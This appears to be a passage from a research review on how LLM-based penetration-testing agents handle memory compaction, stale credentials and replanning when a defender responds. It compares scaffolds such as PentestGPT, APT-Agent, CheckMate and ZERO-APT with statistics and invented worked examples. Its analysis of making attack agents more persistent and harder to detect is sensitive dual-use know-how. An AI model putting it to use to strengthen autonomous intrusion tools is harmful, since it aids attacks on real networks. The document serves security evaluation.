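A summary written with the prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could present the replaced password as still valid. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompt, which asks for progress and key decisions, constraints and preferences, remaining steps, and any critical data. The prompt does not explicitly ask for failed attempts or for when things happened. A model could follow it fully and still write that it has the administrator password and should next use it to log in. The text that introduces the summary also tells the next model to "avoid duplicating work", which might discourage it from checking the password again.

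Min and Chen's remedy is to delete any summary entry that has no source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. This raised success on AppWorld from 76.8% to 82.1%. It would probably not remove a stale entry, because it checks whether a claim has a source, not whether the claim is still true. In the running example, "The administrator password works" has a source in the successful login at turn 20, and once the entry is in one summary, that summary becomes a source for the next.

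### Forgotten, false or unused

An agent may repeat a failed login because its context no longer includes the refusal, because it is relying on false information about the password, or because it fails to use the correct information in its context. These faults need different fixes, and an assessor can tell them apart only by saving the exact text that the scaffold sent to the model at that step.

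If the refusal and the second account are both missing from that text, the agent can't use them. Peng and colleagues found this problem in H-Pentest, an attack framework that summarised its history whenever it passed 6,400 tokens. The summaries often dropped early clues before the agent could follow them up. A summary can also keep an event but omit useful details. Another framework, Tinyctfer, recorded one failed attempt only as "BLOCKED" and left out the target's error message, which identified the rejected character. The agent therefore lacked the detail that would have helped it choose its next attempt.

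If the text still lists an old password as valid, the agent has false information. More memory makes this problem worse, because a scaffold that never discards anything will keep the old password indefinitely. The studies of summaries give little direct evidence about this problem. Some summaries were wrong when a model wrote them, but no defender in those studies was changing the system so that correct entries became false.

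If the refusal and the second account are both in the agent's context and it still tries the old password, it has failed to use information it had. Peng and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent looked up two kinds of relevant knowledge in consecutive turns, tested the first and never returned to the second. Such a failure is the strongest evidence of a limit in the model, but the scaffold may be partly responsible if it buried two important lines in a very long history.

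Peng and colleagues based these findings on reviewing logs from frameworks that differed in their tools, prompts and planning. The logs can therefore show how a memory fault contributed to a failure, but not how much the fault reduced success overall.

### A direct comparison in an attack agent

Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *APT-Agent*, isolated the effect of memory more directly. Their agent used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to break into Metasploitable 2, a virtual machine built with deliberate weaknesses for training, and retrieve a file. No defender responded to the attacks. The researchers tested four kinds of memory, running the agent five times with each.

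| Memory | Successful runs | Duplicated actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 2 of 5 | 40.48% |
| Condensed results only | 2 of 5 | 49.15% |
| Periodic summaries | 1 of 5 | 68.75% |
| Structured log | 5 of 5 | 16.67% |

The structured log recorded each step's number, its command, and whether the step succeeded. Each time the model chose a command, the scaffold showed it the log for the current stage of the attack. Li and colleagues say the summaries did poorly because they lacked details.

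The pattern is striking, but five runs can support very little. Fisher's exact test asks how often a split at least this uneven would arise by chance if the two designs were equally good. For the structured log against full history, there are seven successes in ten runs. The chance that all five runs with the log would be among them is

C(5,5) × C(5,2) / C(10,7) = 10 / 120 ≈ 0.083

An equally uneven split in the other direction has the same probability, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.17, which is not evidence of a difference by the usual standard of 0.05. For the log against periodic summaries, the same calculation gives 2 × 5/210, or about 0.05. This borderline result would not be significant after a standard correction for comparing the log with three alternatives. Full history had two successes and summaries had one, which gives a p-value of 1 and so no evidence that summaries were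 worse.

At the 95% confidence level, five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%, and two successes in five are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Ten runs of each design would have given much stronger evidence if the proportions had held, since 10 of 10 against 4 of 10 gives a p-value of about 0.01.

A larger test in the same paper is better evidence that the log helps. Across seven services on the same machine, the agent succeeded in 59 of 70 runs with the log and 46 of 70 without it. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.02 if the runs are independent. The test only compared runs with and without the log, so it does not show that a log beats a good summary. The researchers also report that the log cut the average length of one stage from 52 iterations to 3, but 52 is hard to reconcile with their limit of 30 iterations per stage.

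In the running example, this log would record a successful login followed by a failed one, but not why the second one failed. The researchers designed the log to stop the agent from repeating failed commands, so the agent might abandon a password that still worked.

### Why repetition may cost more against a defender

A duplicated action against a passive target wastes time and tokens. Against a defender, it could also reveal the agent's presence, although this is an inference that Li and colleagues did not test.

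Suppose an agent takes 48 actions and each duplicate has an independent 2% chance of alerting the defender (both numbers are invented). At the structured log's duplication rate, the agent would produce 8 duplicates and have a 15% chance of causing at least one alert, compared with 33 duplicates and a 49% chance at the rate for periodic summaries. Real alerts are not independent, since several failed logins in a row are more suspicious than the same number spread over a day, and some repeated actions leave no trace on the network. The calculation also ignores alerts caused by other actions.

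If this is right, a memory fault that lowers performance only slightly in an undefended test could lower it much more in a defended one, and retention would fall even if the agent recovered equally well from each of the defender's responses. Some repetition is useful, however, because an action that failed earlier may work after the defender changes the network, and an agent that never retries anything would miss it.

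### Newer models and built-in compaction

Newer models seem to cope better with summaries on ordinary long tasks. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) made agents summarise their history at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well at every threshold where the results were precise enough to compare. GPT-5.4 held up even in runs with 16 or more summaries. On a test of replicating research papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Those scores come from only three papers, with two runs per paper at each setting.

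The researchers argue that the tests make summaries look safer than they are, because the goal never changes and the agent can reread its work from disk. Summaries were much worse at preserving rules that appeared only in the conversation. One benchmark began with three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped about one on average, and by the tenth about two were missing, even though the prompt asked the model to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 lost far fewer rules than either OpenAI model. In an attack exercise, a summary could likewise drop an instruction to stay quiet.

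In a harsher test, *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three and stopped each one partway. One of 12 recent models then shortened the history to about a tenth of its length, and the same agent continued from that summary. Average success fell to 56.7%, or 68.5% with summaries from the best model, Claude Opus 5. Part of the loss may come from the step limit, because the agent had only as many actions left as the original successful run had used. An agent with its full history might sometimes have exceeded that limit too.

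Newer models again did better in all three families that had an older and a newer member in the test, by 5 points for GLM, 6 for Qwen and 14 for Gemini. The effect of a later interruption depended on the kind of task. On coding tasks, success rose from 64.0% when the interruption came a quarter of the way through to 86.1% when it came at three quarters, because much of the work was already in the files. On web research, where the evidence existed only in the history, success fell from 52.9% to 34.6%. When a summary left out something critical, the agent was more likely to repeat work it had already done.

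A network attack probably has features of both. An agent can check again which machines it controls, much as a coding agent can reread its files. But the network holds no convenient list of what the agent has tried and why those attempts failed, and every check risks detection. Notes the agent saved to disk may also be out of date. Good results on coding tasks are therefore weak evidence that a model's summaries will still work when a defender responds.

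Neither study tested the compaction that developers now build into their own services. Salle and colleagues note that Anthropic reports improving results on an internal search test by 29% just by clearing old tool results, and that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its model to work from its own summaries. Peng and colleagues found that the compaction in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Kimi CLI, held up better than the cruder methods in several attack frameworks. The coding agents' compaction started before the context window was nearly full and kept the latest turns intact. All these systems ran DeepSeek v3.2 in the main comparison, so the better memory came from the scaffold.

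## Stored records of hosts, credentials and past attempts

A scaffold can protect important facts from a bad summary by copying them into a state record outside the message history. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues turned to one because their attacker, running Claude Opus 4.6, lost facts in sessions longer than eight hours. As the history neared the context window's limit, the scaffold summarised it, and the summaries dropped credentials and survey results. The agent then rescanned hosts and retried routes it had already completed. The researchers began saving findings to a separate file for each host and stressing vital facts in their messages to the agent, which reduced the loss but did not end it.

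They don't report how much each change helped or which sessions lost facts. But on the company network described earlier, only the session against the Opus 4.6 defender lasted more than eight hours. A defender that only slows an attack may therefore cause memory problems that don't appear in the shorter undefended run.

### What goes into the record

Records differ in what they hold. The log that Li and colleagues tested lists only commands and whether they succeeded. The store described in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) separately lists hosts, services, credentials, open sessions and vulnerabilities. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) gave its attack agent a service that tracks the network's state, so the planning model can look up a fact instead of rereading its history. Using Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo reached at least one important target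 on 37 of 40 undefended networks, compared with 3 for the best earlier design. But Incalmo also let the model plan in ready-made tasks instead of low-level commands, so little of that gap may be due to the record.

It also matters whether a model or fixed code writes the entries. A model that writes its own record chooses what to keep, and it may record a guess as a fact. Fixed code copies whatever matches its rules and misses everything else. The current version of PentestGPT, an open-source attack framework, combines the two. The model proposes an entry, and fixed code accepts it as evidence only if it matches an unbroken stretch of real output. Under its documented rules, a command that ran and returned an error can support a negative finding, but a broken connection to the tool cannot.

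In the running example, the refused login could enter the record but a crash of the login tool could not, so a fault in the scaffold would not count against a valid password. This gives less protection against a brief fault on the target network, because the login command may still finish and return an error. The code can also lose useful facts, because it accepts at most the last 4,000 characters of a very long output.

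### Stored but out of sight

A model's context can lack a fact because the fact was never recorded (a storage limit) or because it was recorded but not retrieved (a retrieval limit). PentestGPT shows how a retrieval limit can occur without a storage limit. At each step, a planning model called the Supervisor chooses one task, and a second model, the Executor, carries it out. The system's database keeps the full history of tasks, attempts and accepted observations, but both models start each step with a fresh context.

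The Supervisor receives the open tasks, the last four closed tasks, six recent observations, anything the current tasks explicitly depend on, and brief history and error notes. The Executor receives its own task, the evidence supporting it, up to two observations from earlier attempts at it, and one note about what went wrong.

The second account, found at turn 45, would stay in PentestGPT's database for the rest of the attack. But it could drop out of the Supervisor's view after six newer observations unless a task depended on it, and a larger database would not restore it to that view. Similarly, one framework that Peng and colleagues examined stores the strategies and findings of each attempt but passes them to the model only when it starts a new round after a failure.

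PentestGPT's maintainers found that the agent sometimes kept surveying a target instead of attacking it, and offered two explanations. Older results may drop out of the Supervisor's context, so it orders the same survey again. Alternatively, the Supervisor may have enough information to attack but keep dividing the survey into smaller tasks, which the maintainers call over-decomposition. Better retrieval would fix only the first problem.

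### A test of better recall

Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, tested the retrieval explanation on two generations of PentestGPT. They added a coverage memory, notes on the parts of the target the agent had already examined. The targets were public practice machines with no defender.

The older system ran Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, in three separate sessions. One planned the attack and maintained a tree of tasks, one wrote commands, and one condensed the output. A person ran the commands and returned the results but made no decisions. The scaffold trimmed the conversation to about forty messages. The newer system used the Supervisor and Executor, both running Claude Opus 4.8, and ran its own commands.

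In the newer system, fixed code copied every accepted observation into the notes, and the Supervisor could consult them before ordering another survey. In the older system, the scaffold added the notes to the planning session's input on every cycle, and the model updated them in an extra call.

The table gives the newer system's results, with averages for decisions and cost.

| Target | Coverage memory | Runs solved | Supervisor decisions | Cost |
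|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | No | 3 of 3 | 3.0 | $0.82 |
| Metasploitable 2 | Yes | 2 of 2 | 3.0 | $0.79 |
| Bob | No | 3 of 3 | 9.3 | $5.99 |
| Bob | Yes | 3 of 3 | 9.0 | $5.98 |
| Tr0ll | No | 3 of 3 | 9.0 | $3.60 |
| Tr0ll | Yes | 3 of 3 | 6.3 | $3.04 |

All 17 runs succeeded, so the notes could not have raised the success rate. The Supervisor consulted them in 16 of its 27 decisions on Bob. The notes were meant to stop the agent from repeating survey tasks with the same objective, but it never repeated one, with or without them.

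Lovelace and colleagues do not treat the drop from 9.0 to 6.3 decisions on Tr0ll as a benefit of the notes, because there was no repeated work for the notes to remove and runs varied widely even under identical conditions. On Bob, runs without notes cost between $1.84 and $10.28. They conclude that a test of long-term memory needs targets long enough for memory to fail, and these three were too short.

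In the older system, the notes slowed reasoning without improving the success rate. Across five runs in each condition on Metasploitable 2, average reasoning time per cycle rose 2.9-fold, from 99 to 287 seconds, while the average number of cycles stayed at 2.4. Runs that short probably never lost anything from a forty-message history. The researchers did not test the notes in the older system on Bob or Tr0ll, where it got stuck and the notes were more likely to help.

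Extra memory can also weaken an agent. In an early version of the newer system, both the Supervisor and the Executor could consult the notes. During one task with a tight turn limit, the Executor used so many turns on lookups that it stopped one step short of full control of the machine. The researchers then restricted the notes to the Supervisor.

### Stuck with the evidence in hand

The older system stalled in one run on Bob and two on Tr0ll, completing 7, 9 and 7 of 14 subtasks. Lovelace and colleagues reviewed the transcripts and concluded that planning was the main obstacle, because each agent had found evidence of a way forward but failed to use it.

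On Bob, the agent gained limited access, then spent about six cycles on variations of one method for extending it and never found the credentials that would have let it do so. In one Tr0ll run, it found a file whose name was the password, but it tried the file's contents as the password instead and then guessed passwords for about ten cycles. The researchers call this fixation, meaning that the agent keeps varying a failed tactic without changing its approach.

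The other Tr0ll run supports their conclusion less strongly. For about two-thirds of the run, the agent repeatedly analysed material as though seeing it for the first time, which the researchers classify as context loss. It then found a useful address, misread what kind of address it was, and spent the rest of the run on that mistake. The misreading explains how the run ended, but by then the agent had already spent much of the run repeating work it had forgotten.

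The newer system, using Claude Opus 5 and no coverage memory, also made three exploratory runs on Enigma, a longer target. All three used up their budget of 60 decisions without gaining access. Each run had 56 to 59 tasks, including one initial discovery, 24 to 26 detailed surveys and 27 to 32 tests of possible weaknesses. Two runs' final records contained no exploitation attempts, and the third contained four, all unsuccessful. One run had to resume after the target crashed, and the restart erased an exploitation task that the Supervisor had already chosen.

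The Supervisor never ordered two survey tasks with the same objective, but it returned to the same two parts of the target 20 to 25 times per run, each time after new evidence appeared. This fits over-decomposition better than forgetting. Forgetting is still possible, because the runs were long enough for old results to drop out of the Supervisor's context, and it could then have ordered similar work in different words. As their next experiment, the researchers propose repeating the runs with the coverage memory switched on, which would help separate the two explanations.

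Lovelace and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions because they ran each condition only one to five times. Solutions to all three main targets had been published, so the models may have memorized parts of them during training. The newer system's lead over the older one is weak evidence about memory, because the model, scaffold and degree of autonomy changed too. The main limitation is that no defender ever made a stored fact false.

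### Entries that a defender makes false

On a network where no defender responds, the main danger is that a useful entry is missing from the record or out of the agent's view. A defender who responds adds another danger by making existing entries out of date. Neither PentestGPT's evidence rule nor Min and Chen's source check can catch these outdated entries.

In an experiment outside security, one outdated statement made two small language models less accurate. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, asked the models 74 questions and supplied four statements with each, one of which contained the current answer. They then replaced one of the unrelated statements with an outdated answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, even though the researchers had told the models that later statements replaced earlier ones. In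 all 50 new errors, the model gave the outdated answer.

The effect may be smaller for passwords. Many of the outdated answers matched common knowledge, while the current ones were invented, such as the claim that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. The models may have preferred what they had learned in training, but they would have no such preference for an old server password. The larger model also lost much less accuracy, and leading attack agents use far stronger models than either of these.

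A defender rarely announces a change, so an agent usually has to infer it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill with 400 everyday conversations, such as one in which a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The best model without added memory, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. When new information concerned the same fact as the old memory, it recognised the old memory as outdated 92% of the time if asked directly. But when a request assumed the old fact was still true, it objected only 30% of the time. A stored plan can lead an agent into the same mistake, because a task such as "use the administrator password to reach the database" assumes that the password still works.

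Chao and colleagues also built a memory system that checks older entries when new information arrives and marks them current, outdated or unresolved. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the gain coming from direct questions and questions containing false assumptions. When the model had to apply a change unprompted, it succeeded 32% of the time on the simpler changes and 43% on those with indirect consequences. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71% and 55% on the same tasks without the memory system. Marking an entry as outdated therefore helps, but the model still has to act on the change.

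A single defensive response can affect many entries. If the defender isolates a server, its stored password and every route through it become useless. *PACMI* (2026) proposes linking each memory to its source and to the memories that depend on it, so that one change can invalidate all the dependent memories. The design keeps outdated entries as history instead of deleting them. An attack agent could use that history, because an outdated password entry still shows that the account existed and what it could reach.

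Records of failure can also go out of date. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, ran a team of attack agents on a small model with 9.7 billion parameters against a defended test service. Three agents used a password that the defender had planted, and the defence cut off their access for 15 minutes. It denied all 58 of their later requests, including attempts to reuse the password minutes later. A record of past attempts might have prevented some of that repetition, but one that listed the service as permanently closed would have been wrong once the block expired.

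*ZERO-APT* comes closer to testing an unrevised record against a defender. It compared four scaffolds, all running Claude Opus 4.7. One of them, Aurora, plans the whole attack at the start and never updates the plan. It succeeded in 84 of 100 runs against the weakest defender, 20 against the middle one and none against the strongest. In the scenario where the researchers had blocked the main route in advance, Aurora succeeded in only 4 of 20 runs even against the weakest defender. The paper's own scaffold succeeded in 18, and Claude Code in 16.

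These results show the danger of relying on old information, but they do not isolate the effect of memory, because Aurora also lacks feedback and replanning. The defender detected attacks but changed nothing on the network. When a detection was convincing, a judge cancelled the attacker's gains for that round.

### Time stamps, sources and rechecking

A time stamp lets an agent estimate whether an entry is still true. Suppose a defender replaces each password at random, at a constant rate of λ = 0.5 per hour. The probability that a password recorded t hours ago still works is

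p = e^(−λt)

The chance that a stored password still works is 88% after 15 minutes, about 37% (e^−1) after two hours, and about 0.05% after 15.4 hours, the median length of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy. A password stored early in such a run would almost certainly no longer work if the agent needed it at the end.

The age of an entry also changes what a failed login means. Suppose 5% of logins with a correct password fail because of a brief fault. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the password is still valid after one failure is

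0.05p / (0.05p + 1 − p)

For a password that last worked five minutes ago, this is 54%, so another attempt is reasonable. For one that last worked two hours ago, it is 3%, and the agent should probably try another route. An agent without timestamps cannot tell these cases apart.

Spare credentials help the attacker if the defender replaces each one independently. With three that are each two hours old, the chance that at least one still works is 1 − (1 − 0.37)³, or about 75%. If the defender replaces all of them together, as the Opus 4.6 defender did on the company network, the chance is 37%, the same as with one credential.

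A constant replacement rate is a simplification, because defenders often replace passwords in response to what the attacker does. In a test of the defence system *BlueSTAR* (2026), an attacker kept returning with a stolen administrator password. The system first ended the attacker's sessions, and it recommended replacing the password only after the attacker had regained access repeatedly. Against such a defender, a heavily used password might stop working long before an unused spare of the same age. A record would then need to show how often the agent had used each password as well as when that password last worked.

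Assessors should document these choices, since they can change the result even when the model stays the same. They should report whether each entry has a time stamp, whether that time marks the entry's first discovery or its last successful use, and what output supports the entry. They should also report whether the planning model sees these details or only the bare entry, and when the agent rechecks entries. An agent that tests a password before every important step will have a more accurate record but a higher risk of detection.

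Testers control the network, so they can compare the agent's record with the network's actual state at every step. They should count false entries separately in the record and in the text that reaches the model, because false entries do little harm and corrections don't help unless the model sees them.

### How a record can raise success and lower retention

None of these studies compared the same agent with and without a persistent record against a defender that responds. The effect on retention is therefore inferred, and the numbers below are invented.

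Suppose an attack depends on one password. An agent without a record often loses track of what it has found, so it succeeds in only 40% of undefended runs. When it does succeed, it has found the password again about 15 minutes before using it. An agent with a persistent record succeeds in 80% of undefended runs, but it uses a password that it stored two hours earlier. If r is the share of stale passwords from which an agent recovers, its defended success rate is

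D = U × [p + (1 − p)r]

The table uses the same replacement rate as before and assumes that the agent without a record never recovers from a stale password.

| Agent | Undefended success | Defended success | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 40% | 35% | 88% |
| Record, no recovery (r = 0) | 80% | 29% | 37% |
| Record, recovers half the time (r = 0.5) | 80% | 55% | 68% |

Adding a record without any means of recovery doubles undefended success but lowers both defended success and retention.

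If the agent with a record recovers from stale passwords half the time, it becomes the most dangerous of the three against a defender, although it still has lower retention than the agent without a record. It would need to recover from only about 12% of stale passwords to match that agent's 35% success rate against a defender.

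## Replanning after a route is closed

Marking the old password as outdated helps an agent only if it then finds another way to its goal. In the running example, it should turn to the second account, which it found at turn 45. Most research on how attack agents replan uses targets with no defender, so it tests how agents recover from their own wrong guesses. The main exception is *ZERO-APT*, whose defender detects attacks but changes nothing on the network.

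### Four decisions after a failure

To replan well, an agent must recognise that a step has failed, decide what the failure means for the route, choose an alternative, and stay with that alternative long enough to test it. After the refused login, the agent could make a mistake at any of these points. It might read an unclear message as success, or guess passwords for hours. It might choose a new route that runs through the same server, or try the second account and drop it after one connection fault.

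Deciding what a failure means is a choice between retrying, abandoning the route and gathering more evidence. The right number of retries depends on how often the step fails when nothing is wrong. The earlier calculation for one failed login extends to repeated failures of any step. If a route is open with probability q before the agent tries it, and each attempt on an open route succeeds with probability s, the probability that the route is still open after k independent failures is

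q(1 − s)^k / (q(1 − s)^k + 1 − q)

Suppose q is 0.8 (an invented figure). For a login, s is 0.95 as before, and a single failure cuts the probability that the route is open to 17%. A difficult step might work only a quarter of the time on an open route, so after three failures the probability is still 63%. An agent that allows three tries for every step will retry the login too many times and give up on the difficult step too early.

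Some scaffolds give this judgement to a separate agent. In *MazeRunner* (2026), a three-agent attack system, a reviewer looks for the cause of repeated failures. It can recommend first going back to an earlier task that was missed or, if small adjustments keep failing, switching to another route from a shared list of tasks and clues. The rationale is that a long history of failures on one task anchors the agent to that task.

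### Where the plan is kept

The simplest design is a reactive loop, in which the model chooses each action from the message history and keeps no separate plan. The model can change course at any turn, but it may lose its record of an alternative route when the scaffold shortens the history.

A task tree stores possible routes as branches, so the agent can return to an earlier fork after a failure. Peng and colleagues note that discoveries in one branch do not easily reach the others. If three branches depend on the server whose password has changed, the agent may have to learn about the change three times.

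Other scaffolds divide the work between roles, with one model planning and others acting or checking. Classical planning instead uses an algorithm to search for a chain of actions that leads from the current facts to the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which become true afterwards. For example, logging in to the server requires a valid password and a working connection, and gives the agent access to the server.

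*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) concludes that explicit planning structures reduce invented actions and improve task completion compared with unguided prompting. But a replanning mechanism does not guarantee a good result. In the undefended tests by Peng and colleagues, two frameworks built around dynamic replanning, both running DeepSeek v3.2, scored 83 and 32 out of 130. Three single-agent frameworks with ordinary reactive loops finished in the top six of 13.

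### Engineering failures and planning failures

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* separates failures that better tools can fix from failures that remain when the tools are adequate. The researchers reviewed 200 failed runs from five attack systems, which they had tested with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on undefended targets. They classified a failure as an engineering failure if the agent described the right approach but carried it out incorrectly, for example by misusing a tool. They classified it as a planning failure if the agent had demonstrated the necessary tools and knowledge but still failed to follow a workable plan.

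Planning failures made up 58% of the total and engineering failures 42%. Forgotten context, which this report counts as a memory failure, accounted for 18% of the total, or nearly a third of the planning failures. The other planning failures were early commitment to one route (16%), a poor balance between surveying and attacking (12%), and breaks between the stages of an attack (12%).

The mix of failure types depended on the length of the attack. On short web challenges, 68% of failures were in engineering, while 79% of those on GOAD, a practice company network with five target hosts, were in planning.

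The researchers say the planning failures all occur because agents cannot tell how difficult a route is while they are on it. They built PentestGPT v2 to estimate this difficulty. It uses a single agent, unlike the Supervisor and Executor version that Lovelace and colleagues tested. The agent keeps a tree of routes and scores the difficulty of each from the estimated number of steps left, the strength of the evidence, the share of the context window already used, and the success of earlier attempts. It surveys further when the score is high and attacks when the score is low. If the score stays very high after three attempts, the agent drops the route, but it reconsiders dropped routes when it finds new credentials.

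The model's estimates of how many steps remained were off by 4.2 steps on average, but they ranked routes fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.71). The agent therefore uses them only to compare routes.

### What tools, planning and memory each added

The researchers added the parts of PentestGPT v2 one at a time, using GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. No defender responded.

| Configuration | Web challenges solved | Machines fully compromised (of 13) | Network hosts compromised (of 5) |
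|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive loop with basic tools | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Better tools added | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Difficulty-guided planner added | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Memory added | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Better tools gave the largest gain on the web challenges, 14 points, but no gain on the network. The planner added 9 points on the web challenges, as well as two machines and one host. Memory added 8 points on the web challenges, as well as one machine and one host.

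This pattern fits the split between engineering and planning failures, but the researchers never tested memory without the planner. If they had added memory first, it might have produced some of the gain attributed to the planner. The network results are also coarse, because each gain is a single host and results on the 13 machines varied by about one machine between trials. The final 85% matches the best of three trials, and the mean was 83%.

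The plain reactive loop was a strong baseline. Four older attack frameworks running the same model solved 50–61% of the web challenges and compromised 7–9 machines and 1–2 hosts, so most of their extra structure brought little benefit. In its best trial, with Claude Opus 4.5, the full system solved 91% of the web challenges, compared with 61% for the best older framework on any model.

Published solutions could have inflated the results on the 13 machines. In a live 2025 competition whose solutions were not yet public, PentestGPT v2 with Claude Opus 4.1 completed 10 of 13 machines. It solved all eight easy and medium machines, two of the three hard ones, and neither of the two in the hardest category.

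### Changing route more often

PentestGPT v2 also searched differently from the original PentestGPT. The figures are averages across the 13 machines.

| Measure | PentestGPT | PentestGPT v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Routes explored | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Backtracking rate | 8% | 34% |
| Steps before a change of route | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| Successful changes of route | 0.4 | 2.6 |

Multiplying the number of routes by the steps before each change gives about 40 for both systems. This rough calculation suggests that the newer agent spread a similar amount of effort over more routes. The comparison does not isolate the planner's effect, because the newer system also had better tools and memory.

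On one hard machine, the original PentestGPT and PentestGPT v2 both obtained scrambled passwords. The original made 47 failed attempts to recover the real ones and never tried another approach. PentestGPT v2's difficulty score rose as failures accumulated, and the agent found a different way past the login.

The same mechanism explains why the agent failed to compromise one machine, its only failure. The route into that machine used a custom protocol with no public documentation. The agent found the right service but abandoned the route after three failed attempts. The researchers acknowledge that the difficulty score cannot distinguish a route that is difficult but workable from one that needs a new idea.

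### Separate planner and evaluator roles

*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether dividing the work between roles helps. It compared three designs on 30 undefended web challenges, three times each, with GPT-5. In the first and simplest, one agent did everything. The second added an evaluator, which judged the agent's reason for each action and could send it back for revision up to three times. The third also added a planner, which surveyed the target and wrote a plan for the other two to follow.

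| Design | Solved at least once | Solved all three times | Successful runs (of 90) | Average steps | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 19 | 12 | 45 | 31.6 | $0.90 | 337 s |
| With evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 | 28.8 | $0.64 | 799 s |
| With planner and evaluator | 19 | 16 | 53 | 24.1 | $0.59 | 926 s |

The extra roles did not increase the number of challenges the agent could solve. Changing the model had a much larger effect, since the single agent solved only 9 challenges with GPT-4.1. The roles may have made success more consistent, but the evidence is weak. Comparing 53 successes with 45 gives a p-value of about 0.3, assuming the runs are independent.

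The structured designs took fewer steps, partly because they gave up sooner. In failed runs, the single agent often used its whole budget of 50 steps, while the design with a planner stopped after about 40 on average. Stopping early saves money on a target that the agent cannot solve, but against a defender it could end an attack that still had an open route.

The planner wrote its plan at the start, and the executor followed it without repeated replanning. The planner identified the right weakness in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the other agents turned 19 of those plans into successful attacks. A good initial plan was enough for most of these fixed targets. The test did not measure whether the planner could write a second plan after the first stopped working.

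### Classical planning

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes CheckMate, a system that combines a search algorithm with a language model. The algorithm lists the actions possible given the known facts, the model picks one, and an agent carries it out. Fixed rules or a language model then translate the result into new facts. This last step lets the planner start with little information about the network, which traditional classical planning cannot do.

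The main test used 120 undefended vulnerable applications. CheckMate gained an interactive session on 88% of them. Wang and colleagues report that it improved success rates by more than 20% over Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, the best existing system they tested. On 20 tasks that both systems could complete, CheckMate cost 53% less and took 54% less time. When the researchers ran tasks three times each, CheckMate succeeded in all three runs of every task, while Claude Code did so on 75% of tasks.

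CheckMate's steps were also less scattered than Claude Code's. On one application, CheckMate needed 3 steps and Claude Code needed 26. Claude Code abandoned its first scans because it lacked permission to run them, although a small change would have fixed the problem. It then wrote its own slower scanners and switched repeatedly between unfinished attacks. In this case Claude Code gave up on good methods too early, which is the opposite of the fixation that Lovelace and colleagues observed.

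An ablation compared CheckMate with plain Claude Code and two modified versions of it, on 20 tasks with three runs each. One version could retrieve information about more than 14,000 specialised tools and tests. The other kept a structured planning file, which it updated after every command. All four systems gained remote access at least once, but CheckMate was the cheapest, fastest and most consistent.

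The retrieval version helps rule out the explanation that CheckMate simply knew about more tools. But CheckMate also had ready-made commands for its actions, which neither modified version had, so some of the savings may have come from those commands rather than the search algorithm.

### When a correct plan stops working

When a defender closes a route that used to work, the agent has good reason to keep trusting it, unlike a route that was a wrong guess from the start. This could mislead a planner like PentestGPT v2's, which uses a smoothed success rate for each route, usually calculated as (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). A new route that has failed three times scores 1/5, or 20%. A route that worked eight times before a defender closed it still scores 9/13, or 69%, after three failures.

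Evidence scores could mislead the agent in the same way. A password that has worked receives the highest score, and the scoring rules keep the highest score that applies. Another part of the system lowers a route's priority after each failure, so the agent would probably abandon a closed route eventually, but it might take longer than it would to abandon a bad guess. The researchers did not test this, and they list active defenders among the problems their design does not solve.

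If a defender changes a password, classical planning could adapt well as long as the scaffold removed the fact that the old password is valid. Removing that fact would rule out every action that depends on the password. However, Wang and colleagues' published algorithm only adds facts after each action, so it could keep offering actions that require the old password.

A defender can close several routes at once, for example by isolating a server, so the number of branches in a task tree may greatly overstate how many real alternatives the agent has. An assessor should count the routes that remain open after each defender response. If none remain, the agent's failure provides no evidence about whether it can replan.

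The agent may also have less time. The design with a planner and evaluator took 24% fewer steps than the single agent but 2.7 times as long. If a single agent needs two hours for an attack and the same ratio holds, the larger design needs about five and a half. At the replacement rate used earlier, a password stored at the start would still work at the end 37% of the time for the single agent and 6% for the larger design. A test without a defender would show the reduction in steps but not the greater chance that stored passwords stop working.

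### Evidence under detection

*ZERO-APT* compared four scaffolds running Claude Opus 4.7, with 100 runs against each strength of defender.

| Scaffold | Weakest defender | Middle defender | Strongest defender | Strongest ÷ weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZERO-APT | 94% | 77% | 52% | 55% |
| Claude Code | 94% | 63% | 37% | 39% |
| PentestGPT | 70% | 41% | 12% | 17% |
| Aurora (fixed plan) | 84% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

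The last column is similar to retention, but its baseline is a weak defender instead of no defender. ZERO-APT and Claude Code were equal against the weakest defender and 15 points apart against the strongest. A test with little or no defence could therefore miss a difference between two scaffolds running the same model.

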